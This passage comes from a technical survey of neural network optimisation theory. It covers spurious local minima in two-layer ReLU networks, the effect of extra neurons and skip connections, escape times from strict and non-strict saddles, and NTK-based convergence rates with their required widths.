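The proof starts from a computer search. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until the gradient almost vanished at a loss clearly above zero. They then bounded three quantities with arithmetic that excludes rounding errors: the gradient norm, at most δ; the smallest curvature, at least λ; and the third derivative, at most B. At distance t from the point found, the loss exceeds its value there by at least

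t(λt/2 − Bt²/6 − δ).

If δ is small enough, the loss is higher everywhere on some small sphere than at its centre, so there must be a local minimum inside the sphere.

Gradient descent often reaches these minima from random starting weights. In 1,000 runs at each size, the share that ended in a spurious minimum was 0.3 per cent for M = 6, 34.6 per cent for M = 10 and 94 per cent for M = 20. One extra student neuron reduced that share to 0.1 per cent for M = 10, but only to 49.1 per cent for M = 19. With two or more extra neurons, no run ended in a spurious minimum at any size tested, up to K = 20.

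### What one extra neuron changes

A follow-up by Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape…*, explains part of this effect. Splitting a neuron w_i into two neurons αw_i and (1 − α)w_i, with α between 0 and 1, leaves the network's function unchanged, because ReLU satisfies σ(αz) = ασ(z) for positive α. A stationary point also remains stationary. Moving a single neuron changes the output, and the resulting increase in loss can mask a downward curvature. When the two copies move in opposite directions, most of their effects on the output cancel, which reveals the downward curvature.

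Safran and colleagues prove that every spurious minimum with K ≤ M and Σ‖w_i‖ ≤ M has at least one neuron that, when split, turns the minimum into a saddle. They could not prove that all minima meet the condition on the norms. In hundreds of runs at each size from 6 to 100, every minimum they found met it, and splitting any neuron produced a saddle. The theorem covers only minima carried over into a wider network and does not rule out new ones.

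For smooth activations, widening a network does not always turn a local minimum into saddles. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) analyzes splitting a neuron into copies that keep its input weights and divide its output weight among themselves. The possible divisions form a flat set of stationary points. If the original point is a nondegenerate local minimum, the set contains either only saddles or both saddles and local minima, and a curvature matrix for the split neuron determines which. Splitting a neuron at a saddle always gives more saddles.

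An extra neuron also removes useful properties of the loss near the global minima. For K = M, Safran and colleagues show that the loss curves upwards in every direction at a global minimum, so gradient descent with small enough steps converges if it starts close enough. With any extra neuron, the loss is not even locally convex, and the bound ‖∇F‖² ≥ cF, the usual basis for a linear rate, fails arbitrarily close to the global minima. It fails, for instance, when two student neurons share one teacher direction and tilt away from it by opposite amounts. Their sum stays the same, and the gradient becomes too small relative to the loss.

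Such directions are rare. Safran and colleagues prove that gradient descent with added noise still converges from a nearby start if the loss satisfies a weaker condition. Their experiments support the conjecture that the student's loss satisfies this condition.

### Families of minima

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape…*, describe the minima of this task in far more detail. They work with the overlaps instead of the individual weights. With student weight vectors w_i and teacher weight vectors w*_j, the overlaps are

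Q_ik = w_i·w_k / d and R_ij = w_i·w*_j / d.

Q contains the overlaps among student neurons, and R contains the overlaps between student and teacher neurons. In this notation, the weights have entries of order one, and each neuron divides its inner product with the input by √d.

Because the inputs are Gaussian, the inner products of the input with all the weight vectors are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are Q, R and the fixed overlaps among teacher neurons. The population loss therefore depends on the weights only through these overlaps, which obey a closed set of differential equations under gradient flow. For K = M = 17, the equations involve 442 distinct numbers, whatever the input dimension. The overlaps don't change at a local minimum, so every minimum must satisfy dQ/dt = 0 and dR/dt = 0.

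The solutions fall into families indexed by k₁, the number of anti-aligned student neurons, which point away from their teacher neurons and so have negative overlap with them. The other student neurons are aligned. Huang and colleagues assume that all neurons within each group behave alike, which reduces the problem to 11 equations when K = M. They solve these numerically for each k₁, and the resulting losses match the levels at which simulated training runs stop. This match supports the assumed symmetry but does not prove that there are no other minima.

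Safran and Shamir print in full a six-neuron minimum that shows how an anti-aligned neuron can be stable. One student neuron has a component of −0.60 along the first teacher direction and 0.22 along each of the other five. Each remaining student neuron has a component of 0.99 along a different one of those five directions and 0.31 along the first, which compensates for the anti-aligned neuron. The six student vectors sum to 0.94 along the first teacher direction and 1.01 along each of the others, while the teacher's vectors sum to 1 along all six. The gradient vanishes at a loss of about 0.025, so the neuron stays anti-aligned.

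Each additional anti-aligned neuron requires more compensation from the other neurons, until the arrangement becomes unstable. The families therefore form a hierarchy with a limited number of levels.

### Ten thousand runs with 17 teacher neurons

Huang and colleagues followed the overlap equations from 10,000 random starts for M = 17 teacher neurons and K = 17, 18 and 19 student neurons. For K = 17, a histogram of the final losses has separate narrow peaks at the calculated levels. The histogram for K = 18 also has such peaks, but for K = 19 almost all runs end near zero loss. Their count by family is as follows.

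| Anti-aligned neurons | K = 17 | K = 18 | K = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The count leaves out runs that ended in other states, about 19 per cent of those for K = 18.

The success rates in the paper's tables agree to within 0.2 percentage points for K = 17 but range from 57.50 to 64.18 per cent for K = 18. For K = 19, a comparison of training methods gives 77.50 per cent for plain gradient descent, well below the 99.63 per cent in the count by family. The higher figure fits better with Safran and Shamir, who found no trapped runs with two extra neurons. All the tables show the large improvement from K = 17 to K = 18, but the failure rate for K = 19 is uncertain.

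With one extra neuron, the family with a single anti-aligned neuron disappears. No run ended there, and Huang and colleagues found no stable solution of its equations. They also took minima from the K = 17 network, added an inactive neuron, and slightly disturbed the weights at random. The weights moved away from the minimum, as the splitting theorem suggests, whereas they stayed close to it when no neuron was added.

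Families of minima with two or more anti-aligned neurons persist, but the extra neuron is now active and overlaps with the other student neurons and the teacher. Splitting a neuron of a K = 17 minimum or adding an inactive one does not produce these arrangements, so they are new minima of the kind that Safran and colleagues could not exclude. About 20 per cent of the runs counted for K = 18 get trapped in the families with three and four anti-aligned neurons.

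When Huang and colleagues forced the student's weight vectors to stay orthogonal and keep a fixed length, the aligned neurons could no longer compensate, and the discrete loss levels vanished. But for K = M = 17, training under this constraint failed altogether, with final losses concentrated around 0.22.

The results also depend on the activation. Leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative arguments, also produced anti-aligned neurons at M = 12. A few runs with a sigmoid-shaped activation produced local minima but no anti-aligned neurons.

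### Removing minima with a skip connection

Changing the architecture can remove minima that extra width cannot. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, published in October, add a trainable linear term to the two-layer ReLU network,

f(x) = b·x + Σ a_i σ(w_i·x).

The vector b is a skip connection, which carries the input to the output without passing through the hidden neurons. The teacher has positive output weights, its weight vectors all lie in one plane, and the inputs are Gaussian. If the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher, every local minimum of the population loss with non-negative student output weights has zero loss.

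Without the skip connection, the result is false at every width. Zimmermann and colleagues construct a two-dimensional teacher with three neurons, at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. For every student with three or more neurons, the loss has a spurious local minimum with positive output weights. This minimum is strict for three student neurons. Splitting one of them leaves it a local minimum, so it persists in wider students, where it is flat. Extra width therefore does not remove bad minima for all teachers. The example does not refute Safran and Shamir's conjecture that enough extra neurons might remove all bad minima for orthogonal teachers, because its teacher is not orthogonal.

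The skip connection works because of the identity σ(z) = ½|z| + ½z for ReLU. With Gaussian inputs, the errors in the two parts are uncorrelated, so the loss of a network without a skip connection splits into

(loss with ½|z| in place of ReLU) + ⅛‖u − u*‖²,

where u is the sum of the student's weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight, and u* is the same sum for the teacher. A trained skip connection can cancel the second term completely. In the remaining term, a weight vector and its opposite are equivalent, because |z| = |−z|.

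A linear skip connection can correct a neuron that points opposite to its teacher vector, because σ(−z) + z = σ(z). Suppose a student matches an orthogonal teacher exactly, except that one weight vector is reversed. Its loss is ½ without a skip connection, but adding one and setting its weight vector b to the teacher vector that the neuron should have matched brings the loss to zero.

The proof first shows that at any local minimum with non-negative output weights, the student's active neurons lie in the teacher's plane. Since direction no longer matters, the proof can treat each weight vector as a line through the origin. At a spurious minimum, the student's and teacher's lines would have to alternate around the circle, which is impossible if the student has more neurons than the teacher. If the numbers are equal, every alternating arrangement has a direction in which the loss curves downwards.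 Generative AI contributed substantially to finding the proofs, which Zimmermann and colleagues checked in the proof language Lean.

The theorem is restricted to a plane, so it does not cover the orthogonal teachers with six or more neurons in the earlier experiments. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that it holds without this restriction, but their argument depends on the order of lines around a circle and has no known counterpart in higher dimensions. The theorem also requires positive output weights, which excludes the hard teachers of Goel and colleagues.

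A weaker version holds for finite samples. If the inputs represent the Gaussian distribution accurately enough, any point with non-negative output weights that has the lowest training loss within a fixed radius has zero training loss. The required accuracy depends on the radius, so bad minima that are lowest only within a very small radius may remain. All these results describe the loss surface, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave open whether they can help analyse the path of gradient descent.

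## If every local minimum is global, how long can gradient descent take?

Gradient descent can take exponentially many steps even if every local minimum is global, because it can spend a very long time near saddle points. If all the saddles are strict, adding a little noise keeps this time short. But networks with three or more layers also have saddles that are not strict, and the time to leave one can grow exponentially with depth.

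### Why random starts miss strict saddles

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle. The result requires that the distribution of starting points have a density and that the step size be below 1/B, where B again bounds how fast the gradient changes.

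The toy network f(x) = awx with the example x = 1, y = 1 shows why. Near its saddle at a = w = 0, the loss is roughly ½ − aw. With u = (a + w)/√2 and v = (a − w)/√2, this becomes

½ − ½u² + ½v².

Each step multiplies u by 1 + η and v by 1 − η. Gradient descent converges to the saddle only if it starts on the line a = −w, where u = 0, and this line has zero area.

For a general loss, the stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems replaces this calculation. Near a strict saddle, the points that stay nearby forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the weight space, so they have zero volume. From a more distant start, gradient descent converges to the saddle only if it lands on that surface after some number of steps. For step sizes below 1/B, a gradient step is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, so the starting points that reach the surface after k steps also have zero volume,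 as does their union over all k.

If all the saddles are strict, there are countably many of them, and gradient descent converges, its limit is a local minimum with probability one. Neural network losses often have continuous families of stationary points, and they have no global smoothness bound B. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to such families and requires the smoothness bound only on a region that gradient descent never leaves.

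Neither theorem limits the number of steps. In the toy example, u takes about log(1/|u|)/log(1 + η) steps to grow to order one. With η = 0.1, that is 145 steps from u = 10^−6 and about 2,400 from u = 10^−100. A random start almost never makes u that small, but gradient descent can if it has to pass several saddles.

### Adding noise near saddles

In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) analysed perturbed gradient descent. When the gradient becomes small, the algorithm adds a random vector drawn from a small ball, then takes ordinary gradient steps for a fixed time before it may add another.

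The guarantee requires the constant B and a second constant H, which bounds how fast the second derivatives change. With high probability, the algorithm finds a point where the gradient has norm at most g and no direction has curvature below −√(Hg). The number of steps is of order

B(F(θ(0)) − F*)/g²,

where F* is the lowest possible loss, multiplied by the fourth power of a logarithm. The number of weights p enters only through this logarithm. Going from a thousand weights to a million multiplies the bound by at most 16. An earlier bound by Ge and colleagues grew at least as fast as p⁴, which would multiply it by 10^12.

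The rate comes from bounding how much the loss falls per step. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a step with a gradient larger than g lowers the loss by at least about g²/B. Near a strict saddle, one perturbation followed by about B/√(Hg) ordinary steps lowers it by about √(g³/H), which again averages g²/B per step. The loss cannot fall by more than F(θ(0)) − F*, so the process must end within the stated number of steps.

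The last step is to show that a random perturbation is enough to escape. If two points in the ball differ only along the direction of most negative curvature, their difference grows exponentially under gradient descent, so they cannot both stay near the saddle. Jin and colleagues prove that at least one escapes if the points start more than a small multiple of r/√p apart, where r is the ball's radius. The points that get stuck therefore form a region like a thin, bent pancake. A random point in the ball typically lies about r/√p from the centre along any one direction, so it is unlikely to land in a region much thinner than that.

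*On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the bound to stochastic gradients. If these gradients change smoothly with the weights, the bound on the number of steps scales as 1/g⁴ instead of 1/g², and still grows logarithmically with p.

### Many saddles in a row

Without the added noise, gradient descent can take exponentially many steps to get past strict saddles. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) constructed a smooth function of p variables on which this happens. If gradient descent starts uniformly at random in the cube [−1, 1]^p, with any step size up to 1/B, then with probability one it stays a constant distance from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in p. On the same function, perturbed gradient descent reaches the neighbourhood of a minimum in polynomially many steps. The same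 contrast holds for Gaussian starting points.

On this function, gradient descent passes p saddles in turn. At each of them one variable has to grow, while the variables whose turn has not yet come shrink. Suppose the function near the first saddle is

−γu² + βv², with β > γ > 0,

and v is the variable that has to grow at the second saddle. Each step near the first saddle multiplies u by 1 + 2ηγ and v by 1 − 2ηβ. The longer u takes to grow, the smaller v becomes, and v later has to regain that lost size at the slower rate set by γ. The total time to leave the second saddle is at least (β + γ)/γ times the time to leave the first, and each further saddle multiplies it by the same factor.

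In the construction, β = e and γ = 1, so the factor is about 3.7. The lower bound is about 136,000 steps for ten variables and 10^28 for fifty. Noise removes the effect because each perturbation restores the shrunken variables to at least the size of the noise. In simulations with five and ten variables, the plateaus of plain gradient descent grew longer by a constant factor at each successive saddle, while those of perturbed gradient descent stayed about the same length.

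Du and colleagues built the function by hand instead of taking it from a neural network. They joined quadratic pieces with polynomials and reflected the result along every axis, which produced 2^p minima of equal height. All saddles on the path are strict, although extending the function to the whole space may create other stationary points that neither algorithm reaches. The minima lie outside the cube where training starts, and they leave open whether the slowdown persists if the minima lie inside it.

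### Saddles without negative curvature

Fast escape depends on saddles being strict, and deep networks break this assumption. Kawaguchi's paper on the local minima of linear networks also examined their saddles. According to *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (2024), linear networks with one hidden layer have only strict saddles, but deeper ones have non-strict saddles, such as the one at the origin in the toy network f(x) = abwx.

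A product of L scalar weights shows how much this matters. Let f(x) = w_1w_2⋯w_L x, with the single example x = 1, y = 1, so that training has to make the product equal to 1. If all weights start at the same value, they stay equal under gradient flow, and their common value w obeys

dw/dt = w^(L−1)(1 − w^L).

While w is small, the last factor is almost 1, so w grows at the rate w^(L−1). For L = 2 this is exponential growth, and the time to leave a neighbourhood of zero is about log(1/w(0)). For L ≥ 3 it is about

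1/[(L − 2) w(0)^(L−2)].

If each weight starts at 0.01, the output reaches ½ after about 4.6 time units with two layers, 100 with three and 5,000 with four. With a step size of 0.1, this takes roughly 46, 1,000 and 50,000 steps. With ten layers, the time is about 10^15 units.

Almost all the training time is spent leaving the saddle. Once the four-layer network's output reaches ½, the loss falls to one millionth in less than two more time units. The starting size matters as much as the depth: starting the four-layer network at 0.1 instead of 0.01 cuts the escape time from 5,000 time units to 50.

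The theorem of Jin and colleagues does not help here, because its guarantee already holds on the plateau. With L = 4 and all weights at 0.01, the gradient has norm 2 × 10^−6 and the most negative curvature is −3 × 10^−4. With g = 2 × 10^−6 and H = 1, the guarantee allows curvatures down to −1.4 × 10^−3, so the starting point already satisfies it, although the loss there is almost ½. The algorithm's perturbation is also at most about g/B, which is tiny compared with the weights unless B is very small.

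*The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (2021) reported the same difference in experiments on deep linear networks with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Adam quickly left the neighbourhood of a strict saddle but needed many epochs to leave that of a non-strict one. Anandkumar and Ge showed that an algorithm that needs more computation can escape some saddles without negative curvature, but that the problem becomes NP-hard when the flatness extends to still higher derivatives. No efficient method can therefore deal with all such saddles unless P equals NP.

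The scalar formula also holds for larger networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) finds that a linear network of depth L with initial weights of size α leaves the origin after a time of order log(1/α) for L = 2 and α^−(L−2) for L > 2.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved a similar law for networks with smooth activations such as tanh. If the first r layers start at a small scale α and the others at scale one, the escape time under gradient flow is of order

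- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- log(1/α)/Γ for r = 2, and
- α^−(r−2)/Γ for r ≥ 3.

Here Γ is the norm of E[yx], the average product of the input and its label. The exponent depends on the number of small layers rather than the total depth, so a ten-layer network with two small layers escapes in logarithmic time.

The proof works because an activation like tanh is nearly linear for small arguments, so the small layers grow together almost as they would in a linear network. In simulations with one to six small layers, Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant for each r at the smallest starting scale, and the law then closely predicted the escape times at the other scales. The theorem requires positive Γ, which excludes targets with no linear correlation with the input, such as parities of two or more random bits. It also covers only the first escape and does not bound the time to reach low loss.

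### Exponential time with standard initial weights

The long waits in the scalar example come from starting all weights close to zero, but weights of ordinary size can also cause long waits. Shamir (2018) proved this for the same product of L scalar weights in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*. The theorem assumes Xavier initialisation, a standard scheme that for layers of width one draws the weights independently with mean zero and variance one. It covers Gaussian and uniform weights and losses such as the squared error. With a probability that approaches one exponentially fast in L, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in L to get within a fixed distance of the minimum loss. This holds even if the step size grows exponentially with L, provided the growth rate is small enough.

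Xavier initialisation, which is meant to keep the output at a reasonable size, gives the product of the weights variance one at every depth, but this variance comes from rare, very large products. The average absolute value of a standard Gaussian weight is below 0.8, so the average absolute value of the product of L weights is below 0.8^L, which is about 2 × 10^−10 for L = 100. The derivative of the loss with respect to each weight has the product of the other L − 1 weights as a factor, so it is just as small. Most of the proof shows that the gradient also stays small throughout a region around the start that gradient descent takes exponentially many steps to leave.

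Starting all the weights near 1 avoids a tiny initial product, but the product still becomes tiny later if the target is negative. To reach a target of −1, the product has to pass through zero. At first all the weights shrink together, and by the time each has fallen to 3/4, their product is at most (3/4)^L. Shamir proves that gradient descent from this start also takes a number of steps exponential in L. If the weights start exactly equal and L is even, they never reach the target, because they stay equal and an even number of equal weights can't have a negative product.

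For the squared loss, Shamir gives a nearly matching upper bound of e^(cL) log(1/ε) steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent and under mild conditions on the initial weights. At any fixed depth, convergence is therefore linear, with the number of steps growing only as log(1/ε), but the constant factor grows exponentially with depth.

Wider layers can avoid the problem, because a matrix can change continuously into another while going around the flat region near zero. To test this, Shamir trained products of two to eight 25 × 25 matrices to equal minus the identity matrix. Under Xavier initialisation, and when the matrices started very close to the identity, the number of steps appeared to grow exponentially with depth. Adding more randomness to the near-identity start removed this growth. Experiments with other targets suggested that exponential times are not particularly common in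 wider networks. The theorem therefore shows that a convergence proof has to use more than the absence of bad local minima, such as the width of the layers or the spread of the initial weights, but not that deep linear networks are hard to train in general.

### Parity in tree tensor networks

A linear network cannot represent a parity, so we cannot learn from its saddles how training behaves on a target known to be hard. Furman and colleagues study tree tensor networks, which extend linear networks to such functions. The weights are held at the nodes of a tree, and each node receives vectors from its children and sends one vector to its parent. A node's output is linear in each incoming vector separately but not in all of them together, as xy is linear in x and in y. A tree without branches is a deep linear network.

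With branches, the network can compute logical formulas. If the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent the bits 0 and 1, a node with two inputs can act as any logic gate, and the tree can compute any formula that uses each input bit only once. The parity of d bits is such a formula, built from d − 1 two-bit parity gates.

Furman and colleagues prove that, for every target the network can represent exactly, every minimum-norm local minimum of the population squared loss is global. A setting of the weights is minimum-norm if no other setting with the same output has a smaller sum of squared weights. Gradient flow that starts at a minimum-norm setting stays among minimum-norm settings, and a penalty on large weights drives training towards them. The authors checked the theorem in Lean.

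The condition on the norm is necessary. A small network with three branches has a spurious local minimum at which the squared weights sum to 14, although weights with a sum of 8 produce the same output. Even without the condition, every non-optimal point has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. The remaining obstacles are stationary points that are not global minima. A second theorem checked in Lean shows that at any such point, some node uses fewer dimensions of a connecting vector than are available, so a smaller network could produce the same output.

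For the parity of all d bits, one such point is very flat. All weights equal ½ there, and the network gives both answers the same score on every input. The order of a saddle measures its flatness. At a small distance s from a saddle of order k, the loss is below its value at the saddle by at most a constant times s^(k+1). A strict saddle has order 1, and the origin of the product of L scalars has order L − 1. Furman and colleagues prove that the parity saddle has order at least d/2 when d is a power of two and at least 4. They conjecture that the order is d − 2, which agrees with their numerical checks for d = 4 and d = 8.

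The proof shows why so many weights have to change together. Each of the d/2 nodes at the bottom of the tree receives two input bits, and at the saddle it ignores both. Parity has no correlation with any function that ignores even one bit, so a weight change can correlate the output with the target only if it alters all d/2 bottom nodes and the root at once. The gain is a product of at least d/2 + 1 small changes, similar to the product of small weights in the scalar example.

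The geometry suggests that gradient descent would leave this saddle very slowly, but Furman and colleagues do not prove a bound on the escape time or show that training comes near the saddle. The hardness result comes from Kearns's theorem, which is about the parity of an unknown subset of the bits, while the saddle calculation is only about the parity of all the bits. The paper therefore does not establish that the saddle causes the hardness.

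### From a landscape to a rate

A landscape theorem gives a rate when its conditions hold by a definite margin. Jin and colleagues require positive numbers g₀, κ and ζ such that at least one of three things is true at every point: the gradient has norm at least g₀, some direction has curvature below −κ, or a local minimum lies within distance ζ. Perturbed gradient descent then comes within ζ of a local minimum in a number of steps of order

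B(F(θ(0)) − F*)/g², with g = min(g₀, κ²/H),

again up to logarithms. If the loss is also strongly convex near its minima, or meets a somewhat weaker condition there, ordinary gradient descent finishes at a linear rate.

They work this out in full for the loss

½‖UUᵀ − M‖²,

where M is a positive semidefinite d × d matrix of rank r and U has r columns. Up to a constant factor, this is the population loss of a two-layer linear network that uses the same weights in both layers, for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Every local minimum is global, and the margins g₀, κ and ζ depend only on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of M. No global B or H exists, but the proof shows that U stays bounded during training, which is enough. Let q be the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. Starting at the saddle U = 0, the algorithm needs on the order of

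r q⁴ log⁴(dq) + q log(1/ε)

steps to come within distance ε of a global minimum, if M is scaled so that its smallest nonzero eigenvalue is 1 and the failure probability is fixed. The first term covers the escape from saddles and does not depend on the target accuracy.

Deeper networks do not satisfy the margin condition. For a product of three or more scalars, the gradient and all curvatures are zero at the origin, and no minimum is nearby. Safran and colleagues showed that the usual conditions for linear convergence in the final phase fail close to the global minima for two-layer ReLU students with extra neurons.

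A proof can still succeed if it shows that training stays away from the flat regions. In the product of L scalars with equal weights w, the gradient satisfies

‖∇F‖² = 2L w^(2L−2) F.

If w starts between 0 and 1, it only grows, so its starting value gives a lower bound on ‖∇F‖²/F for the whole path. For L = 4 and a start at 0.9, ‖∇F‖² stays at least 4.2F, so the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−4.2t). From a start at 0.01, the same argument gives a constant of only 8 × 10^−12, although the loss surface is the same.

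## How does a very wide network yield a convergence rate?

A very wide network can fit its n training samples while each neuron's weights stay extremely close to their random starting values. In that region the gradient has a known lower bound relative to the loss, so the loss falls at a linear rate. The first proof for ReLU networks needed about n⁶ neurons. Later proofs need far fewer, but most describe training in which the features barely change.

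### Following the predictions

Du and colleagues track the network's predictions on the n samples instead of its weights. Let u be the list of predictions f(x_i) and y the list of labels. The errors y − u determine how the weights move, and the movement of the weights determines how the predictions change. Under gradient flow, the two steps combine into

du/dt = H(t)(y − u(t)).

Here H is the NTK matrix for the trained weights. Its entry H_ij measures how far correcting the error on sample j also moves the prediction on sample i. (Du and colleagues minimise the sum of the squared errors, not their average, which only changes the unit of time.)

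If H were constant, the error along each of its eigenvectors would shrink like e^(−λt), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue would then set the convergence rate.

In a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights of ±1, a neuron contributes to H_ij only if it is active on both inputs. H_ij is therefore x_i·x_j times the share of neurons that are active on both. For unit inputs and infinitely many random neurons, this becomes

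H_ij = x_i·x_j (π − arccos(x_i·x_j))/(2π).

The eigenvalue λ₀ in the theorem of Du and colleagues is the smallest eigenvalue of this limiting matrix.

The convergence rate depends on how similar the inputs are, as an example with two inputs shows. The diagonal entries of the kernel matrix are ½, and if the off-diagonal entry is h, the eigenvalues are ½ + h and ½ − h. For orthogonal inputs, h is zero, so both eigenvalues are 0.5. For inputs with inner product 0.99, h is about 0.473 and the eigenvalues are about 0.973 and 0.027. The error in the slowest direction then takes about 18 times as long to shrink as it does with orthogonal inputs.

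Whether this matters depends on the labels. Suppose the initial predictions are zero. If the two similar inputs have the same label, the error lies along the fast direction, and the loss falls to one millionth of its initial value after about 7 time units. If their labels are 1 and −1, the network has to produce opposite outputs for nearly identical inputs, and the same decrease takes about 253 units.

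### Why the matrix barely changes

The weights change during training, so the proof has to show that H(t) stays close to its infinite-width limit. At the start, each entry of H(0) is an average over m independent neurons. With about n²/λ₀² neurons, up to a logarithmic factor, the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is at least ¾λ₀ with high probability.

After that, H changes only when a neuron switches on or off for some sample. If a neuron moves by at most R, it can change state on x_i only if its initial inner product with x_i was between −R and R. This inner product is a standard Gaussian, so the probability of this is at most 0.8R. Du and colleagues add up the possible changes over all n² entries of H and conclude that its smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 if no neuron moves further than a small constant times δλ₀/n², where δ is the allowed failure probability. For 1,000 samples, that distance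 is less than one millionth, while a Gaussian weight vector with 100 entries has a length of about 10.

Large width keeps the neurons within this distance. Each neuron's output is multiplied by 1/√m, so its speed is at most √(n/m)‖y − u‖. If the errors fall exponentially, the total distance it travels is at most of order

√n ‖y − u(0)‖/(√m λ₀).

The network can still fit the labels because each neuron's movement changes the output by about 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m, and m such changes in the same direction add up to order one.

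The proof that the errors fall exponentially relies on the neurons staying close to their starting weights, and the proof that they stay close relies on the errors falling exponentially. A contradiction argument establishes both together. If any neuron reached the permitted distance, there would be a first time at which this happened. Until then H would have had no eigenvalue below λ₀/2, so the errors would have fallen exponentially. But in a wide enough network, no neuron can travel that far while the errors fall exponentially, so no neuron ever reaches the permitted distance and the errors fall exponentially throughout training.

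The required width m comes from comparing the distance travelled with the distance permitted. The distance travelled shrinks like 1/√m, so each factor in the comparison is squared in the required width. The permitted distance, of order 1/n², contributes n⁴, the factor √n in the speed contributes n, and the initial squared error, of order n, contributes another n. Together these give n⁶.

For discrete steps, the main term removes a fraction of about ηλ₀ of the squared error at each step, while second-order terms can add back a fraction of up to η²n², so the step size has to be of order λ₀/n². Du and colleagues also prove the gradient-flow result when both layers train, but the required width grows by a logarithmic factor.

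They tested such networks by training them on 1,000 random inputs with random labels. Wider networks converged faster, their neurons switched less often, and the largest movement of any neuron was smaller. These trends agree with the proof, although the networks were necessarily far narrower than the theorem requires.

### From n⁶ neurons to n/d

Du and colleagues used only elementary probability bounds and expected that the required width could be reduced. A smooth activation helps because H changes gradually instead of jumping when a neuron switches. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, treat both ReLU and smooth activations for two-layer networks. According to He, their ReLU result requires about n⁴ neurons. For smooth activations, the square root of the number of weights must exceed n, according to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent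 for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025). With md hidden weights, this means a width of about n²/d.

For deep networks, *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) requires about n⁴ neurons per layer. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, reduce this to n³ for gradient flow on all layers of a network with a smooth activation. They assume that any sufficiently small group of inputs is linearly independent.

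The improvement comes from a sharper bound on how much the NTK moves. The NTK's rate of change depends on a similar quantity for three inputs, whose rate of change depends on one for four inputs, and so on. The three-input quantity starts at order 1/m instead of 1/√m, because its leading term vanishes at a random start. Each entry of the NTK therefore changes at a rate of at most about (1 + t)/m at time t, ignoring logarithms. For the average loss, training takes a time of order n/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue at the start. In that time each entry changes by at most about (n/λ)²/m, which can lower the smallest eigenvalue by at most n times as much. Keeping this drop below λ/2 requires a width of order (n/λ)³.

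Tsipory and colleagues compare several other bounds. Nguyen and Mondelli require n² neurons in only one layer of a deep network whose later layers become narrower. Song and colleagues require n^(5/3)/d neurons in a two-layer network. Montanari and Zhong require only n/d, but they assume that the inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere, that n grows at most polynomially with d, and that the output has a large scaling factor.

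| Result | Network | Width | n = 1,000, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU | n⁶ | 10^18 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Two layers, ReLU | n⁴ | 10^12 |
| Huang and Yau | Deep, smooth activation | n³ | 10^9 |
| Nguyen and Mondelli | Deep, one wide layer | n² | 10^6 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Two layers, smooth activation | n²/d | 10^4 |
| Song and colleagues | Two layers | n^(5/3)/d | 10^3 |
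| Montanari and Zhong | Two layers, random inputs | n/d | 10 |

These widths leave out constants, logarithms and the smallest eigenvalue, which can matter more than the power of n. In the two-input example, raising the inner product from 0 to 0.99 multiplies the factor 1/λ₀⁴ in Du and colleagues' theorem by more than 100,000.

Any proof that relies on a positive smallest eigenvalue of H needs a width m of at least roughly n/d. The matrix H has n rows, and its rank is at most the number of trained weights, which is about md in a two-layer network. If md is less than n, the smallest eigenvalue is zero.

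Restricting the labels removes this barrier. Ji and Telgarsky proved that a width growing like a power of log n is enough for two-layer ReLU networks with the logistic loss, provided the limiting kernel can separate the classes by a margin. This assumption rules out arbitrary labels. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* points out that their proof uses a scaling property of two-layer ReLU networks that deeper ones lack.

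### A landscape condition near the start

The proof of Du and colleagues in effect shows that ‖∇F‖² ≥ cF along the training path. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, study this inequality as a property of a region of the loss surface. They call it the PL* condition, after Polyak and Łojasiewicz. The original Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition has F minus its minimum value in place of F, so checking it at a point requires knowing that minimum. *Fit without fear* (2021) suggests that this is why the condition had not been used more widely in optimisation.

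Suppose the PL* condition holds in a ball around the starting weights. Under gradient flow, √F then falls by at least √c/2 for every unit of distance travelled, so the whole path is no longer than

2√(F(θ(0))/c).

If the ball's radius is larger than this, training cannot leave it, and the loss falls exponentially to zero. The condition therefore implies that the ball contains a global minimum. For gradient descent with finite steps, Liu and colleagues use a ball with a radius of order 1/c.

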